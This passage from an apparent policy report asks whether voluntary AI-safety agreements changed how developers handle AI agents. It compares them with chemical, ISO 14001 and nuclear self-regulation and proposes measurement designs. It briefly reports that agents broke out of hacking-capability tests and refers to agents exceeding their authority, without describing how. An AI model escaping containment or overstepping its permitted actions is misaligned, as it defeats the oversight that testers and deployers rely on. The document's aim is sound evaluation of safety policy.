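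The break-ins also took place during tests of the agents' hacking abilities, a kind of test that the White House commitments encouraged. A company that keeps a promise to test its agents thoroughly gives them more opportunities to escape from a test. Compliance could therefore have increased incidents during testing while reducing harm after release. The incidents are clearer evidence of a gap in the commitments than of broken promises, because the passage on red teams asked companies to pay attention to cyber capabilities and tool use but didn't explain how to isolate an agent under test.

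Comparing developers doesn't help much either. The two companies at the top of the AI Safety Index are also among those that disclosed incidents in the summer. They build some of the most capable agents, test them heavily and publish more than most, and each of these would raise the number of known incidents. A developer that ignores surveys and publishes little may have no incidents on record because nobody looked for them.

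### Changes that an agreement may have caused

Crediting an agreement with a change in practice requires ruling out other causes, mainly an incident, a law or a customer's demand. The table lists the best candidates for changes that agreements caused.

| Change | Evidence that an agreement caused it | Other explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Several companies published frameworks in February 2025 | The Seoul deadline fell in that month | Few, but this is a document and not a practice |
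| Five companies published or updated fuller frameworks by mid-2026 | They continued work promised in Seoul or earlier | Legal deadlines in the US and EU were close |
| OpenAI and Anthropic gave a US government institute access to their models | They had promised in 2023 to share information with governments | Both may have wanted government testing anyway; other signatories didn't do the same |
| OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access like that of employees | It matched a promise by Anthropic | The summer's incidents; public pressure |

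The last case is the most interesting for agents because it would let outsiders see how a developer contains its agents. Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). OpenAI was matching its rival, but both companies made their promises soon after the break-ins, and an Anthropic researcher had just resigned with a public warning. An outsider could start to test the promises by asking for the evaluators' names, their start dates and one decision they changed.

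There is better evidence that companies' own policies have changed practice. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks on its own computer. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology under its Preparedness Framework and switched on the safeguards required at that level. Two months earlier Anthropic had applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 under its own policy. In both cases staff had a written threshold to apply before anything had gone wrong, though the companies might have added the safeguards anyway.

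Those safeguards were mainly meant to stop people from using the models to make weapons, and they weren't designed to stop an agent from exceeding its authority. Both policies also predate the Seoul summit, so they are evidence for written policies in general, not for agreements between rivals.

Technical protocols have clearly changed how products connect, since thousands of them now exchange messages in MCP's format. But the surveys that found many MCP servers without authentication suggest that safety didn't automatically follow. There seems to be no public case where a pledge made with competitors explains a developer's decision to delay an agent or restrict its access better than an incident, a law or a customer does.

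### Evidence from other industries

Other industries have had voluntary agreements for decades, and a few have data good enough to compare members with non-members.

#### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The American chemical industry launched Responsible Care in 1989, when its reputation was still suffering from the 1984 Bhopal disaster, in which a leak from a pesticide plant in India killed thousands. The main trade association required every member to join. The programme's codes listed more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that it hadn't expelled anyone for falling short.

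King and Lenox studied 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. US law required the facilities to report their toxic emissions whether or not their owners had joined. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business. Companies that joined were already polluting more than their peers, whereas people usually expect cleaner companies to join.

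The industry's total emissions fell by almost half over the period, but members of Responsible Care improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. Their evidence therefore doesn't establish that the programme made members worse, though it does count against the claim that members improved faster.

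They suggest an explanation that also applies to AI, which is that membership made careful and careless companies look alike, so a careless one could join, attract less criticism and relax its efforts. They also note that members may just have reported their emissions more fully, which is the same problem as in the invoice example.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger dealt with selection more thoroughly in a later study, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which followed 2,735 plants from 1988 to 2001. In the raw figures, toxicity-weighted air pollution relative to plant size fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and 2.6% at others. But the two groups also differed in other ways that affect pollution, including the regulations they faced.

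To separate these influences, the researchers looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. For example, if regulators in New Jersey force a company to clean up its plant there, joining Responsible Care costs the company less, so it is more likely to join. If it joins, its plant in Louisiana also becomes a member's plant. The pressure in New Jersey shouldn't directly affect pollution in Louisiana, so any change in pollution there is more likely to come from the programme. The method would fail if the company used what it learned in New Jersey to clean up its Louisiana plant.

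After this correction, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found no reduction in pollution that they could attribute to membership. In several versions of the analysis, members' plants had 7% to 9% more air pollution for their size than comparable plants. Pollution at all plants was falling by about 6% a year, so joining offset roughly a year's reduction.

In both Responsible Care and the Accord, leading companies wanted to protect a shared reputation, the text required procedures but left the results to each member, and the organisers had no real penalties. The Accord may do better because it requires an outside auditor, which Responsible Care lacked during the years both studies covered. But the companies may write the standards that the auditors use.

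#### ISO 14001

To be certified under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, an organisation must have procedures for reducing its environmental impact, but the standard sets no limit on pollution. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 facilities regulated under the US Clean Air Act. They found that certified facilities reduced emissions more than uncertified ones, even after accounting for each facility's past pollution, record of obeying the law and decision to seek certification.

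The result is encouraging for ISO/IEC 42001, which works in much the same way. The most obvious difference from Responsible Care is that an outside certifier visits and can withhold the certificate, so an audit may help even if it covers only procedures. But a chemical plant's managers can measure its emissions and adjust their procedures when emissions rise, whereas a company can't measure nearly as accurately how often its invoice assistant exceeds its authority, so it has less information for improving its procedures. The facilities in the study also had a regulator checking their emissions, and most deployers of agents have no equivalent.

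#### Inspections of nuclear power plants

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its teams, which include experienced staff from other companies' plants, regularly inspect and rate each plant. King and Lenox report that the political scientist Joseph Rees judged INPO highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

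Nobody can reliably measure INPO's effect, because every US company with a nuclear plant joined, leaving no comparison group. Plants became safer during the 1980s, but regulators had also tightened the rules after the accident, and operators had more experience. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention the same difficulty with programmes that nearly all the firms in an industry join at once. The Accord has the same problem because six of the largest American developers signed it on the same day.

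INPO also worked under unusually good conditions. It had few members, and they competed much less than AI developers do because the government regulated their markets. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could shut down a plant. INPO twice gave the commission its own assessment of a plant, and the commission ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. SAFA would also have few members, but they compete fiercely, and no regulator is ready to act on its findings.

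| Scheme | Who checked members | Comparison | Result | Nearest equivalent for agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care, before 2002 | Members themselves | Members' plants and others | No reduction; 7–9% more air pollution in some estimates | The Accord, apart from its auditors |
| ISO 14001 | Outside certifiers | Certified and uncertified facilities | Larger cuts in emissions at certified facilities | ISO/IEC 42001 |
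| INPO | Inspectors, including staff from other plants | None | Success according to Rees; no estimate of the effect | SAFA, if it gains the power to inspect |

These cases support outside checks backed by a real threat. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly writes that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or a threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check members. However, three industries are a small sample, and they differ in many other ways. Another, simpler argument for outside checks on agents is that companies have a reason to be generous when they grade themselves.

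### Building the comparison into an agreement

Researchers could study the chemical industry because the law made every large plant report its emissions in the same way. Agreements about agents have no such data behind them, but their drafters can create some at modest cost. The most useful step is to start measuring before the agreement takes effect:

> Starting six months before this agreement takes effect, each signatory MUST record every quarter how many actions its agents took, how many breached the agents' limits and how many of those breaches its own monitoring detected.

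The count should include minor breaches and near-misses, because serious incidents are too rare to show whether agents have become safer. Even if every incident came to light, a fall from 10 serious incidents one year to 7 the next could easily be luck, since two years with the same underlying risk would typically differ by about four. There would have to be about 75 incidents in the first year for a 30% fall to stand out from chance. A group of companies could record that many minor breaches in a month.

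The signatories also need a comparison group. Vendors outside the agreement may refuse to share their figures, and even if they share them, the selection problem remains. A better method is to stagger the start. If twelve vendors agree to add a new approval step for large payments, they can draw lots so that six add it in January and six in July. Drawing lots makes the two groups similar on average, and a new model or a wave of fraud in the spring would affect both. Comparing the two groups' breaches between January and July would then give a fair estimate of the step's effect.

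Vendors seldom finish installing a new safeguard on the same day, so drawing lots would mostly settle an order that would otherwise depend on which engineers were free. Some vendors will object that this leaves half the customers without the safeguard for six months, which would be a good objection if the safeguard were known to work and all twelve could install it at once. Vendors shouldn't wait to install a safeguard against severe harm, such as a limit on what an agent under test can reach, even though they will then have weaker evidence about how much it helped.
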